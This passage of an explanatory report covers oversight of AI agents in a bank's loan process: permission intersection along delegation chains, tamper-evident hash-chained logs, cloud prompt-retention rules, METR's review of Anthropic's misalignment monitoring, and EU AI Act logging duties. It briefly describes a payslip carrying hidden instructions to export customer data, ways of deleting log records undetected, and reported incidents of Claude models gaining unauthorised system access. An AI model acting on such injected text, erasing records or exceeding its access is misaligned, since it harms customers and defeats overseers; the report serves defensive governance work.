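| Output return | Salesforce's reply arrives | All six |
| Audit emission | The system seals the record | Modify the record; otherwise only reverse the action afterwards |

Most rule checkers can only allow or refuse an action, but this one can interrupt an agent in six ways. It can *pause* the agent until a check finishes, or indefinitely, which amounts to a refusal. It can *escalate* the decision to a person. It can *narrow* the agent's permissions and let it continue, or *modify* a request, for example by replacing an account number with a stand-in code. It can *defer* an action until some condition holds, with a deadline after which it decides again. It can also *roll back* to an earlier checkpoint and undo what the agent has done since.

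Tallam's central requirement, "stop-anywhere mediation", is that all six interruptions must be available at all seven points. The paper's own list does not meet this requirement, as the table shows. The gap matters most at the end, because Salesforce already has the score by the time the system seals the record.

The design requires explicit authorisation for actions that cannot be reversed, such as sending an email. In the paper's banking example, an agent that helps a customer-service representative must get a person's approval before it sends a payment.

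Approval depends on what an action does, whichever tool the agent uses. If the bank's rule covered only SaveScore, an agent could avoid it by editing the customer record with another tool. A rule covering any change to a credit score would cover both tools, provided somebody had labelled them correctly.

### Permissions along the delegation chain

An agent's effective permissions are those that everyone in the delegation chain holds, leaving out any that have expired. In set notation, this is the intersection:

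`K* = K(officer) ∩ K(intake) ∩ K(scoring)`

Suppose the three have these permissions:

```
Loan officer:   read_application, read_history, write_score,
                email_applicant, approve_loan
Intake agent:   read_application, read_history, write_score,
                email_applicant
Scoring agent:  read_application, read_history, write_score,
                export_histories

Effective:      read_application, read_history, write_score
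```

The scoring agent has the `export_histories` permission for its nightly review of existing loans. If hidden instructions in a payslip told it to export everyone's payment history, the system would block the export, because neither the officer nor the intake agent has that permission. Without this rule, the officer's task could trigger an export the officer had no right to make, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem.

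Tallam also checks each handover and rejects any grant that includes a permission the giver lacks. The scoring agent would therefore never receive `export_histories` for this task. The intersection still matters for expiry. If the officer delegates for 30 minutes at 10:00 and the intake agent delegates for 30 minutes at 10:20, the later grant would run until 10:50 on its own. The intersection ends it at 10:30, when the officer's grant expires.

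The chain records what each person or agent was allowed to do at the moment of delegation. If the bank withdraws the officer's access at 10:05, the scoring agent can still use the delegated permission until 10:30, as with a token already issued.

The rule can also block legitimate work. If the officer lacks `read_history`, only `read_application` and `write_score` remain, and the scoring agent cannot do its job. The bank could then start a separate chain for that one read, with the risk team as its origin, and link the new chain's record to the officer's request.

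### What 5,000 random chains leave unproved

Tallam wrote a program for the core of the reasoning plane and generated 5,000 random delegation chains, each up to six steps deep. The program's answer matched the intersection every time, and it rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the giver lacked. With 32 policy clauses to check, a decision took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, which is negligible when an agent's action takes at least 100 milliseconds.

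With no failures in 5,000 trials, the failure rate on similar random chains is probably below 0.06%. Real chains have difficulties that random ones may not. The officer might hold "read customers of this branch" and the intake agent "read applicant 4711". A program that only compared names would find nothing in common and block the loan, although one permission includes the other. Google, Amazon and Salesforce also name their permissions differently, so somebody would have to write a translation between them. A mistake in that translation could lead to the wrong answer even if the program calculated every intersection correctly.

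The tests used a simulated agent and simulated versions of the other four planes, so they provide no evidence that a company could stop a real agent at all seven points. Tallam acknowledges that the tests are not a formal proof and that a full-system evaluation is still to come.

Another test covered 1,000 made-up workflows in which an investigator has only some of the records. The paper's definition requires the list of actions the agents might have taken to shrink or stay the same as records are added, because each record should rule out some of them. But the paper reports as a success that the reconstruction never shrank, which is the opposite of what the definition requires. The result is therefore weak support for the claim that partial records can limit what an investigator has to consider.

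### A short hash chain

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has changed the records. A hash is a short value calculated from data, and in a hash chain the calculation of each record's hash includes the previous record's hash. The following toy version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new credit score and keeps the last three digits.

| Record | Score | Calculation | Hash |
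|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 610 | 7 × 0 + 610 = 610 | 610 |
| 2 | 710 | 7 × 610 + 710 = 4,980 | 980 |
| 3 | 540 | 7 × 980 + 540 = 7,400 | 400 |
| 4 | 680 | 7 × 400 + 680 = 3,480 | 480 |

If somebody changes the second score to 610, the record's stored hash no longer matches the correct one, 880. Correcting the stored hash changes every later hash, and the last one becomes 580. Deleting record 2 also causes a mismatch, because record 3's hash would then have to be 810. Real systems use far stronger functions, and Tallam requires a signature on every record, so an intruder without the signing key cannot rebuild the chain.

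Deleting record 4 leaves no mismatch, because no later record depends on it. In 2,000 trials that each deleted one record at random, the chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions. The 11.8% it missed were all deletions of the last record, which suggests the test logs had only eight or nine records each. The chain would catch a larger share of random deletions in a longer log. But somebody hiding a recent action would delete the newest records, and the chain alone would never reveal that.

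The remedy is to give the latest hash regularly to someone outside the system. If an auditor holds 480, a chain that ends in 400 is incomplete. With this addition, the program detected every deletion. But if the bank sent the hash only once an hour, an intruder could still remove anything newer than the last one sent undetected.

A hash chain also cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by numbering the entries for each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents. If entry 57 follows entry 55, one is missing. The recording software sits outside the agents and holds the signing keys, but it would still miss a call to Salesforce that bypassed its channels. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends stating what each mechanism is evidence for and what it assumes. For the bank, a signature on a score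 would show which system recorded it, but not that the score was right.

### Why records from several clouds are hard to join

Tallam leaves this problem open. The hash chain assumes one coherent set of records, but a task that crosses clouds leaves records in several places, each with its own access and retention rules. The design gives related records common identifiers, as a trace does, but has no protocol for combining the records into one verifiable set.

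The paper gives gaps between organisations as one of its reasons. If the bank rented its scoring agent from a credit bureau, each company would hold half of the evidence and could refuse to share it. *AI Identity* adds that both sides need matching records of what one delegated to the other, and that no standard for such logs is widely adopted.

The paper also gives retention as a reason, although it discusses companies' policies rather than legal duties to delete data. Suppose an applicant has a right to have old data erased. Removing the whole record would break the chain, so the bank could delete the content and keep the hash, as Sardianos and colleagues propose. But a credit score between 300 and 850 has only 551 possible values, so anyone with the hash could hash them all and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the bank would have to add a random secret to each score before hashing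 it, then delete the secret along with the score.

The paper warns that someone with a stolen signing key could forge delegations or tamper with the log, but it does not connect this to the cross-cloud problem. Across clouds, the bank must also decide who holds the keys. If it signed everything itself, a dishonest administrator could rewrite the whole history. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), each organisation signs its own log with its own key and shares only the public key others need to check it. This leaves two separate chains that can be compared. Sardianos and colleagues point out that one organisation's logs are no defence against a dishonest recorder inside it, but contradictions with another organisation's records can expose the dishonesty.

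Differing clocks would also cause trouble, though Tallam does not mention them. If Amazon's clock is two seconds ahead, Google's log may show a payment history being read before the scoring agent asked for it. Within one chain, the hashes fix the order of events regardless of the clocks. To fix the order across two chains, the scoring agent could send its latest hash with the request, and Google could store that hash in its own record. The bank cannot arrange this alone, because Google decides what its log contains.

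### AgentKernel and AGL-1

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on making the checks impossible to bypass. It criticises Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit because the toolkit's core policy engine runs in the same process (a running program with its own memory) as the agent. The checks are separate from the language model, but malicious code inside the agent's process could change the rules or skip them.

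AgentKernel runs the checks in separate software. An agent can reach its model, tools and stored data only through three adapters, and it never holds its own private key. Before a tool starts, AgentKernel lists the files and network addresses the tool may use. It enforces the list with eBPF, a Linux feature, and the limits also apply to any program the tool starts. At PocketOS, a narrow enough list could have kept the coding agent from opening the unrelated file that contained the token.

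AgentKernel also intersects permissions along the chain, but it does so between rule-makers too. The developer, the company running the agent and the checks on the current situation must all allow a permission. An agent that creates another must give it a credential that has no more permissions than its own and lasts no longer. Revoking the first agent's credential then cancels those of all its descendants. This would help with the problem Chan and colleagues raised, that agents may keep running after the agent that created them stops.

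The design depends on closing every other route, which Zou and colleagues leave to whoever deploys it. A central registry issues all the identities, so anyone who stole its signing key could forge any agent's identity. The researchers have not yet measured AgentKernel's speed or its resistance to attack under realistic conditions. The bigger obstacle for the bank is access to the operating system. Microsoft controls it in Copilot Studio, where the intake agent runs, so the bank could not install eBPF checks there. The bank could install them for the scoring agent only by running that agent on Linux machines it controls.

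Sure's AGL-1 is an operating model that sits above the vendors' tools and leaves enforcement to them. It divides governance into seven areas, including access to knowledge, agents' memory and control of their actions, and specifies the minimum evidence for each. For an action, the minimum is the agent's identity, its planned steps, its tool calls with inputs and outputs, any approval and the result. AGL-1 also suggests several owners for each of five areas, including control of agents' actions, so the bank would still have to name one person who can stop the scoring agent.

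AGL-1 covers some failures that permission checks may miss. Sure describes a customer-support agent that follows an outdated policy document. The agent may have permission for everything it does, in which case a system that checks only permissions would let it continue. AGL-1 requires monitoring for outdated sources.

The roadmap schedules an inventory for the first 30 days and records that can reconstruct decisions by day 90. It doesn't schedule kill switch procedures until days 90 to 180, although AGL-1's minimum controls include ways to interrupt an agent. A bank whose agents already handle loans should put those procedures first. AGL-1 is the easiest of the three designs to adopt because it needs no new software, but Sure presents no test of whether it reduces incidents.

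### Whether cloud providers would open the hooks

The five-plane design needs hooks, places where an outside program can inspect an agent's work and intervene. Tallam writes that all agent software offers a hook when the agent calls a tool, but few products offer one when it forms its plan. A company that can hook only tool calls would cover one of the design's seven points, which is close to what it could get from existing commercial gateways. Amazon's gateway arguably covers parts of two other points, since it can hide tools and check a call's inputs.

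Providers have some reason to open their platforms. Most large customers use several platforms, and a bank may refuse to run an agent it cannot control. Microsoft now shows activity from agents on rival clouds, Anthropic exports traces, and AWS gave Cedar to a neutral foundation. Tallam, who discloses taking part in a Cloud Security Alliance working group on the subject, wants a common standard for these hooks.

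Most of these steps let outsiders see what an agent does, which is a small concession for a provider. A hook for changing the agent's plan would let a competitor's product control part of the service. It could also slow the agent down and leave the two companies arguing over who caused a mistake. Simpler agents may also have no separate plan to inspect, because the plan exists only as text that the model is about to write.

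Providers therefore seem likely to keep adding hooks for observation. If they offer control over plans at all, they will probably offer it first through their own products. A bank that wants more has the best chance of getting it before it signs a contract. It could ask for a way to pause the agent from outside and a log field where it can store a hash from another cloud.

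## What a model's developer can see in other companies' clouds

The bank's scoring agent runs on Amazon's cloud, but the language model it calls may come from another company, such as Anthropic. Anthropic wants to know how people use its Claude models because criminals could use them for cyberattacks and the models themselves might do harm that nobody asked for. It sells Claude directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The rules on what Anthropic can see differ between these routes, and several of the rules changed during 2026.

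### Who holds the prompts

The strictest rules apply to Anthropic's most capable models, which it calls covered models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, all versions of either Fable, which anyone can buy, or Mythos, which only approved partners can use. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days on every platform. By default, this also applies to customers who previously had "zero data retention", an arrangement under which nobody stores their prompts or outputs. If Anthropic's filters flag material, the company can keep it longer, for up to two years according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

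The table shows the default treatment of Fable prompts in November 2026.

| Route | Who runs the model | Who stores prompts and outputs for 30 days | Who looks for misuse | What reaches Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Everything |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Everything |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon, including human review of flagged material | No prompts or outputs |
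| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google | Google's staff, and automated tools from Google and Anthropic | Google's and Anthropic's documents disagree |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Everything |

Two of these routes, Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock, are easy to confuse because customers pay Amazon for both. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that customers sign in through Amazon, but Anthropic runs the service and processes the prompts. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the service and processes the prompts. The bank's finance department could not tell from its Amazon bill which company was holding applicants' payslips. Google Cloud now also offers a version of Claude managed by Anthropic, alongside the one Google manages itself.

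Anthropic always operates its models on Microsoft's cloud, but customers can choose to have some less powerful ones, such as Opus 5.5, hosted on Microsoft's machines. Fable is available only on Anthropic's machines. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, when a model is hosted on Microsoft's machines, any prompts Anthropic keeps stay on Microsoft's cloud, including flagged ones that Anthropic may review. Usage data, identifiers and safety-filter scores still go to Anthropic's own systems.

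Whether anyone can review an agent's prompts depends on the model as much as the route. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon would store nothing if the scoring agent used Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, whatever settings the bank chose. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic could then check the agent's past prompts for signs of misuse. If the risk team switched to Fable 5.2, Bedrock would refuse the agent's requests until an administrator agreed to storage and possible human review by Amazon. The bank would also have to check where the prompts are stored, because if it let Amazon send requests to other regions to find capacity, Amazon would store the prompts in the region that handled them.

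Other developers have similar rules. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes 30 days of logging for OpenAI's flagship models, in storage that Google owns in the United States. A Google customer that doesn't want its prompts stored can ask for an exemption, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

### Amazon's change of course

Amazon's promise to Bedrock customers used to be simple. In AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon said that it did not store or share customers' prompts, and that developers had no access to the accounts where their models ran.

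That changed on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers who wanted the model on Bedrock had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. Customers could not choose another setting. Securosis argued that this destroyed the reason for using Bedrock, which was to have a neutral company between the customer and the developer, and made Bedrock "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features".

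By November, Amazon had stopped passing Fable prompts on. It still stores them and may have its own staff review them, because Anthropic requires human review. Amazon kept the June setting so that existing customers' software would still work, and now treats it as permission for Amazon's own review.

Anthropic's contract may still allow it more access to customers' content than Amazon does. The June version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* stated that selling through Amazon and Google gave the company no access to customers' content there. A later version makes an exception for covered models, letting the company store and review prompts that customers send through a cloud. If that clause still applies, Bedrock customers depend for protection mainly on Amazon's current practice, which Amazon describes as the position "today".

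The position at Google is less clear. In July, Google Cloud described a feature that sends prompts and responses to the developer's safety team in real time, in a form the customer cannot tamper with. In August, its steps for enabling Fable 5 included turning this feature on, and in November it still required the feature for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's page, however, the stored data stays in Google's cloud. Google may not have updated its instructions since the policy changed, or Anthropic's tools may examine the data without moving it. A customer can check whether sharing is switched on in its own project, which is a better guide than either company's documentation.

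### One operator on three routes

Suppose a company runs research agents for its clients and buys Claude through Bedrock, Google and Microsoft. It sends each request to whichever cloud has spare capacity, a common way to avoid delays. Someone steals one client's login and uses the agents to prepare an extortion campaign. The preparation takes 120 requests, each harmless-looking on its own, and each cloud happens to receive 40.

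| Who | Requests it could examine later if the agents use Fable 5 | If they use Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 40 | 0 |
| Google | 40 | 0 in the 30-day log, by default |
| Anthropic | 40 from Microsoft's route, and Google's 40 if sharing is on | At most the 40 from Microsoft's route |
| The operator | 120, if it keeps its own logs | 120, if it keeps its own logs |

With Opus 4.8, no outside company has a right to combine the 120 requests. With Fable 5, Anthropic's terms may give Anthropic that right, but it would still lack the third of the requests that Amazon holds. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* lets Google combine data to detect abuse, but doesn't give it access to data that Amazon or Anthropic holds.

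Anthropic might not recognise the pattern even with 80 requests. It would need to know that a Google project and a Microsoft subscription belong to the same operator, and that the same client was behind both sets of requests.

Only the operator can see everything. Anthropic advises customers, for example in *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, to keep at least 30 days of logs for investigating misuse. Small operators may not have anyone to read the logs, and a dashboard such as Agent 365 would help only with the agents and activity it covers. An operator involved in the extortion would have no reason to investigate.

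### Sharing warnings without the prompts

A cloud provider can warn a model's developer about a customer without sharing what the customer wrote. An older contract between Anthropic and Bedrock customers describes such an arrangement, in which Amazon told Anthropic how much a customer used the service and whether someone had submitted harmful content, but did not pass on the content.

An April 2026 version of Amazon's abuse policy allowed Amazon to give model developers anonymised figures from its filters (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*). These figures might show that a type of abuse was becoming more common, but they would not have helped Anthropic connect a suspicious Bedrock customer to an account elsewhere, because they did not identify anyone. The current version no longer mentions the figures, so it is unclear whether Amazon still sends them. Amazon can question a customer about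 suspected abuse and suspend its access, but other clouds would not necessarily find out.

In September, Anthropic announced a different arrangement, worked out with more than 100 customers, including security chiefs from the largest American banks. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how customers can store the logs in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberweapons or the use of stolen credentials. Warnings go to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to read the prompts.

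This would suit an honest operator whose client's login was stolen, because the operator knows its clients and can lock the account. Anthropic might still miss the campaign if it scans each cloud's logs separately. It promises equivalent controls on all three clouds but has not said whether its systems can combine the logs from them.

The arrangement is weaker when the customer is the wrongdoer, because the warning would go to the people causing the problem. Anthropic has some protection against this, since it decides which customers qualify, its real-time filters still check all traffic, and it can withdraw the arrangement after misuse. Until the new system is ready, which on Bedrock means until 31 December 2026, eligible customers can use Fable without any storage, so nobody outside those companies can look for patterns across their past requests.

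### What customers and Anthropic each stand to lose

Customers have good reasons to object to a developer storing their data. The bank's prompts contain applicants' incomes and debts. Companies told Anthropic that every additional firm holding their data means notifying their own customers and changing contracts, and that rules in some industries limit who may read certain information. Where the data is processed can also be a problem. InfoQ (2026) quotes an anonymous practitioner on Reddit who said that a big Dutch bank doesn't allow Claude through Microsoft's cloud. This is only one comment, but it fits the documentation. Anthropic handles the data on that route, and in November the United States was still the only area within which Microsoft offered to keep Claude's processing.

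Anthropic argues that some misuse is visible only across many requests. It gives espionage and extortion campaigns as examples, and reports that some attempts involved credentials stolen from its business customers. These customers would therefore benefit from monitoring too. The Drift thefts support this argument, because few of the victims noticed them on their own.

Even if someone should look across requests, it doesn't follow that Anthropic's employees have to do it. Amazon already reviews flagged Fable traffic itself, and under Anthropic's new arrangement the customer does the review. If either alternative works, human review by the developer seems hard to justify for a regulated bank, but neither has been running long enough to tell.

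Confidentiality also limits what Anthropic can claim about its models. It has written of "substantial evidence of attempted misuse", but any count based on the prompts it can read leaves out Bedrock. A fall in that count could mean that misuse had declined or that it had moved to a service Anthropic cannot see. Studies of what people use Claude for have the same limitation, since Bedrock's customers may well differ from Anthropic's direct customers. Amazon and Google could fill part of this gap by publishing the number of confirmed misuse cases for each model, which would not expose any customer's prompts.

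### Anthropic's own agents and METR's review

None of these contracts limits what Anthropic can see when its own staff use Claude. It runs the models, controls the accounts and can store every prompt. Even so, its monitoring has had gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026, which disclosed that for eleven months, filters meant to stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons had not covered contractors' chats. The blogger thezvi's outline of the report, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. In July, Anthropic had also announced three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

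METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the August report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. This is the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend while doing work where it could cause serious harm. Anthropic had rated this risk as low, up from very low in February.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the rating as a best guess, mainly because they judged that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because they expected Anthropic's safeguards to prevent one. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public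 evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They did not test the monitoring, so their finding is a judgement about Anthropic's account of it. The finding is still a useful warning about published safety claims, because people who saw more of the evidence became less confident in the monitoring.

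Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, and did neither. METR clarified some wording and improved a method in response to Anthropic's comments, but Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions.

On 15 October, five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced much wider access for a team of six from METR. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that the six can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The October reviewers had started earlier and did not have this access. The new team should be able to check Anthropic's monitoring directly instead of relying on its description, at least for agents inside the company. For Claude on Bedrock, they would be as limited as Anthropic is, because Amazon keeps the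 prompts.

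## The duty to keep logs: the EU AI Act

So far, product settings and contracts have determined whether anyone has a record of an agent's work. The EU's AI Act, a law that sorts AI systems by the risk they pose, will make some of these records compulsory. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including evaluating a person's creditworthiness. According to William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that this includes scoring for consumer loans and mortgages, whether the lender runs the model itself or another company supplies it. The bank's scoring agent is therefore high-risk when it scores people, but not when it scores companies.

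### A start date of December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same date for the duties of both providers and deployers.

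The bank may have even longer to comply if it puts its scoring agent into service before 2 December 2027, because the duties would then apply only once the agent's design changes significantly. Without such a change, a bank could launch an agent in November 2027 and run it for years without being subject to the duties.

Few agents stay the same for that long. The amended law does not specify whether replacing the language model, say Claude Opus 4.8 with Fable 5.2, is a significant change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the related concept of "substantial modification". A new model replaces the part of the agent that makes the decisions, so a bank would be unwise to rely on the exception after such a change.

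### Provider and deployer in the loan process

The Act gives most duties to the provider, which is the organisation that develops an AI system or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. These definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's compilation of the amended text. Putting a system into service includes building it for one's own use, so a bank that builds its own scoring agent is both provider and deployer. Supplying services that the bank builds into the agent does not make Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Salesforce the agent's provider.

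| Arrangement | Provider of the scoring system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank builds the agent on Amazon's cloud | The bank | The bank |
| The bank rents the agent from a credit bureau | The bureau | The bank |
| The bank rents it and puts its own name on it | The bank, though a contract can divide the duties differently | The bank |
| The bank rents it and substantially modifies it | The bank | The bank |
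| The bank uses a general-purpose assistant to score applicants | The bank, because it changed the assistant's purpose | The bank |

A bank's lending department could fall into the last row by accident if staff started asking an AI office assistant to rate applicants. The assistant's maker would then have to give the bank documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified, for example in its terms, that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. In that case, the bank would have to comply without this help.

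The intake agent is harder to classify. The Act exempts systems that only do a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment. An agent that copies figures from a form would probably qualify, although the bank would have to document why the exemption applies and register the agent in an EU database. The exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal circumstances. If the intake agent started marking applicants' incomes as unstable, the bank would probably lose the exemption.

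The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the draft guidelines also address systems in which several components jointly influence a decision. If the bank has to treat its two agents as one system, the logging duties cover both.

### What the logs must contain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, track the system's performance after launch, and let the deployer monitor it. The Act lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who checked the result, for remote biometric identification but not for other high-risk uses such as credit scoring. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

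A default OpenTelemetry trace would probably not be enough. It leaves out prompts and tool inputs, so it would not show that the scoring agent had misread a loan amount, the kind of risk the records are supposed to help identify.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, systems must "technically allow" recording. Amazon's gateway allows it even while recording is switched off, so a bank might argue that the default settings comply. That argument seems weak, because nobody can monitor an agent from an empty log.

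Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. If the bank kept logs for only six months, an applicant refused in January could complain in August and find out how the system was designed but not how it handled the application. Six months seems short for decisions about loans that run for years, and a supervisor might well expect more. Anthropic's 30-day store of prompts would not meet the minimum, so the bank needs its own copy.

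### People who can stop the agent

The Act also requires human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out.

The bank would therefore need a way to stop the scoring agent at Amazon, since revoking its Microsoft identity would not be enough. It would also have to decide what happens to half-processed applications.

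The requirement for authority could be awkward for the bank because loan officers are likely to notice strange scores first, but the risk team controls the agent. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and whom to contact next.

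If the bank has reason to think the agent endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend the agent and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it uses such a system. Before first use, it must assess the agent's effect on people's fundamental rights, describe the process in which the agent works and send the results to the authority. That description is the closest the Act comes to requiring a map of the whole chain, but it covers the planned process and not what happened to any one application.

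### A step whose log nobody has to keep

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Suppose the bank rents its scoring agent from a credit bureau. The bureau's agent sends each payment history to an outside company's tool, which sorts the payments and returns a monthly income. The company sells this tool for bookkeeping, so the tool is not high-risk on its own. For one applicant, it misses the wages from a second job and returns €1,900 instead of €2,900. The bank refuses the loan, and the applicant complains four months later.

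| Step | Who controls the log | Duty to keep it for six months |
|---|---|---|
| The intake agent sends the application | The bank | Yes, if the agent is high-risk or part of the scoring system |
| The scoring agent calls the tool and calculates a score | The bureau | Yes, as provider |
| The tool sorts the payments | The tool's maker | None under Article 19 or 26 |
| The bank receives the score | The bank | Yes, as deployer, for the scoring system's logs that it holds |

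The tool's maker is neither provider nor deployer of the scoring system, so it could delete its logs after a week without breaching either article. The bureau's records would still show the payment history it sent and the income figure of €1,900 it received. An investigator could see that the income was wrong but might not find out why. Running the tool again would help only if its maker had not changed it since.

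Reclassifying the tool would not solve this. The bureau might count as the tool's provider because it uses a bookkeeping product to assess borrowers, but the maker would still control the logs.

The gap is smaller if the bank builds the scoring agent itself, because it can then turn on logs at both Amazon and Google. But Google's database, not the AI system, writes the Data Access log, so the duty to keep "automatically generated" logs may not cover that log. The bank should therefore have the agent record its own side of the call.

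### Whether contracts close the gap

Defenders of the Act can reply that only the duty to keep logs depends on who controls them, and that the design duty in Article 12 applies regardless. If the bureau cannot trace what an essential component does, its system arguably fails Article 12, no matter who holds the missing log. The bureau would then have to find a tool that provides better records.

Article 25 also requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Since the July amendments, a breach of this duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The bureau therefore has a strong reason to ask the tool's maker for six months of logs.

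This reply works fairly well for a supplier the bureau deals with directly, but Article 25 does not mention logs, so the two companies have to work out what access is necessary. The new fine applies to "providers and operators". The Act defines operators as providers, deployers, importers and a few similar roles, so a company that supplies only ordinary software might not face the fine. Suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose AI models don't need an agreement.

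The bank isn't a party to the bureau's agreement either, though it has to answer the applicant. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, and according to CERRE, guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain were still being prepared in June. Until the terms and guidelines exist, the bank would do better to put the requirement in its own contract with the bureau. It could ask the bureau to obtain logs from every supplier that affects a score, mark them with the loan application's number and keep them as long as the bank keeps its own.

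### The special rule for financial institutions

The Act reduces duplicate paperwork for banks but still requires them to keep an agent's logs, which must form part of the records they already keep under financial services law. If a bank follows that law's rules on internal governance, the Act treats its duty to monitor the agent as fulfilled. A bank that is a provider can also rely on those rules for most of its quality management, but not for risk management, monitoring after launch or reporting serious incidents.

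The rule could also allow one half of a record to be deleted before the other. Banks often have to keep financial records for years, while a credit bureau that is not a financial institution might delete its logs after six months. In a dispute ten months after the decision, the bank could prove that it received a score of 540 but not how the bureau's agent arrived at it.

### The register of technology suppliers

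Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has also required banks in the EU to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. For each contract, the register lists the supplier, the type of service and the business function that depends on it. It includes relevant subcontractors for critical or important functions.

The register would show a supervisor that the bank's lending depends on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Salesforce. It might also reveal that the credit bureau relies on the maker of the income tool, which the bank may not have known. But the register lists contracts, not agents, so one scoring agent and a thousand agents under the same Amazon contract could look identical. It also does not show what any agent is allowed to do or has done. If an employee switched on an agent in software the bank already uses, the register would not need a new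 entry.

A register of current contracts would also have missed SpyCloud's leftover Drift token, because the contract behind it had ended.

Two other parts of DORA are more useful for finding and investigating agents. Banks must keep an inventory of their technology assets and the connections between them, which could reasonably include agents. Their contracts for critical or important functions must also include rights to inspect and audit the supplier. If the bureau's scoring service falls under this rule, the bank already has some legal backing to request the logs that Article 26 does not require it to obtain, though this is of little use once the supplier has deleted them.

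### Voluntary guidance from Singapore and Australia

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends that companies limit an agent's tools and data before launch, make named people accountable for it, require human approval at important points and monitor it in use. The AI Act's logging articles, by contrast, apply to high-risk AI systems in general. The July amendments mention agentic AI in a list of codes for the outside bodies that assess some systems.

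The Singaporean framework also covers less risky agents. The AI Act's logging duties would probably not apply to an agent that sends marketing offers to a bank's customers, though such an agent could still leak their data. A bank that followed Singapore's advice would monitor the agent too.

The Australian report by Reid and colleagues treats logs of the whole execution chain and persistent agent identities as foundational, so it would be natural to include the income tool's step in the record. Renting the scoring agent would move the loan process from the report's first level, where a single organisation runs the agents, to its second, where several organisations work under agreed rules. At a third level, agents interact on the open internet with no central authority.

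Reid and colleagues expect new kinds of failure at each level, and the controls also move further out of any one organisation's reach. The AI Act's duty to keep logs covers only logs under an organisation's control, so it is weakest where they expect new problems. Their report identifies who could act on each risk and where nobody can, but it does not recommend laws. NIST's work on agent identity is also voluntary for banks.

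### Who would check

| Rules | Who checks the bank | When |
|---|---|---|
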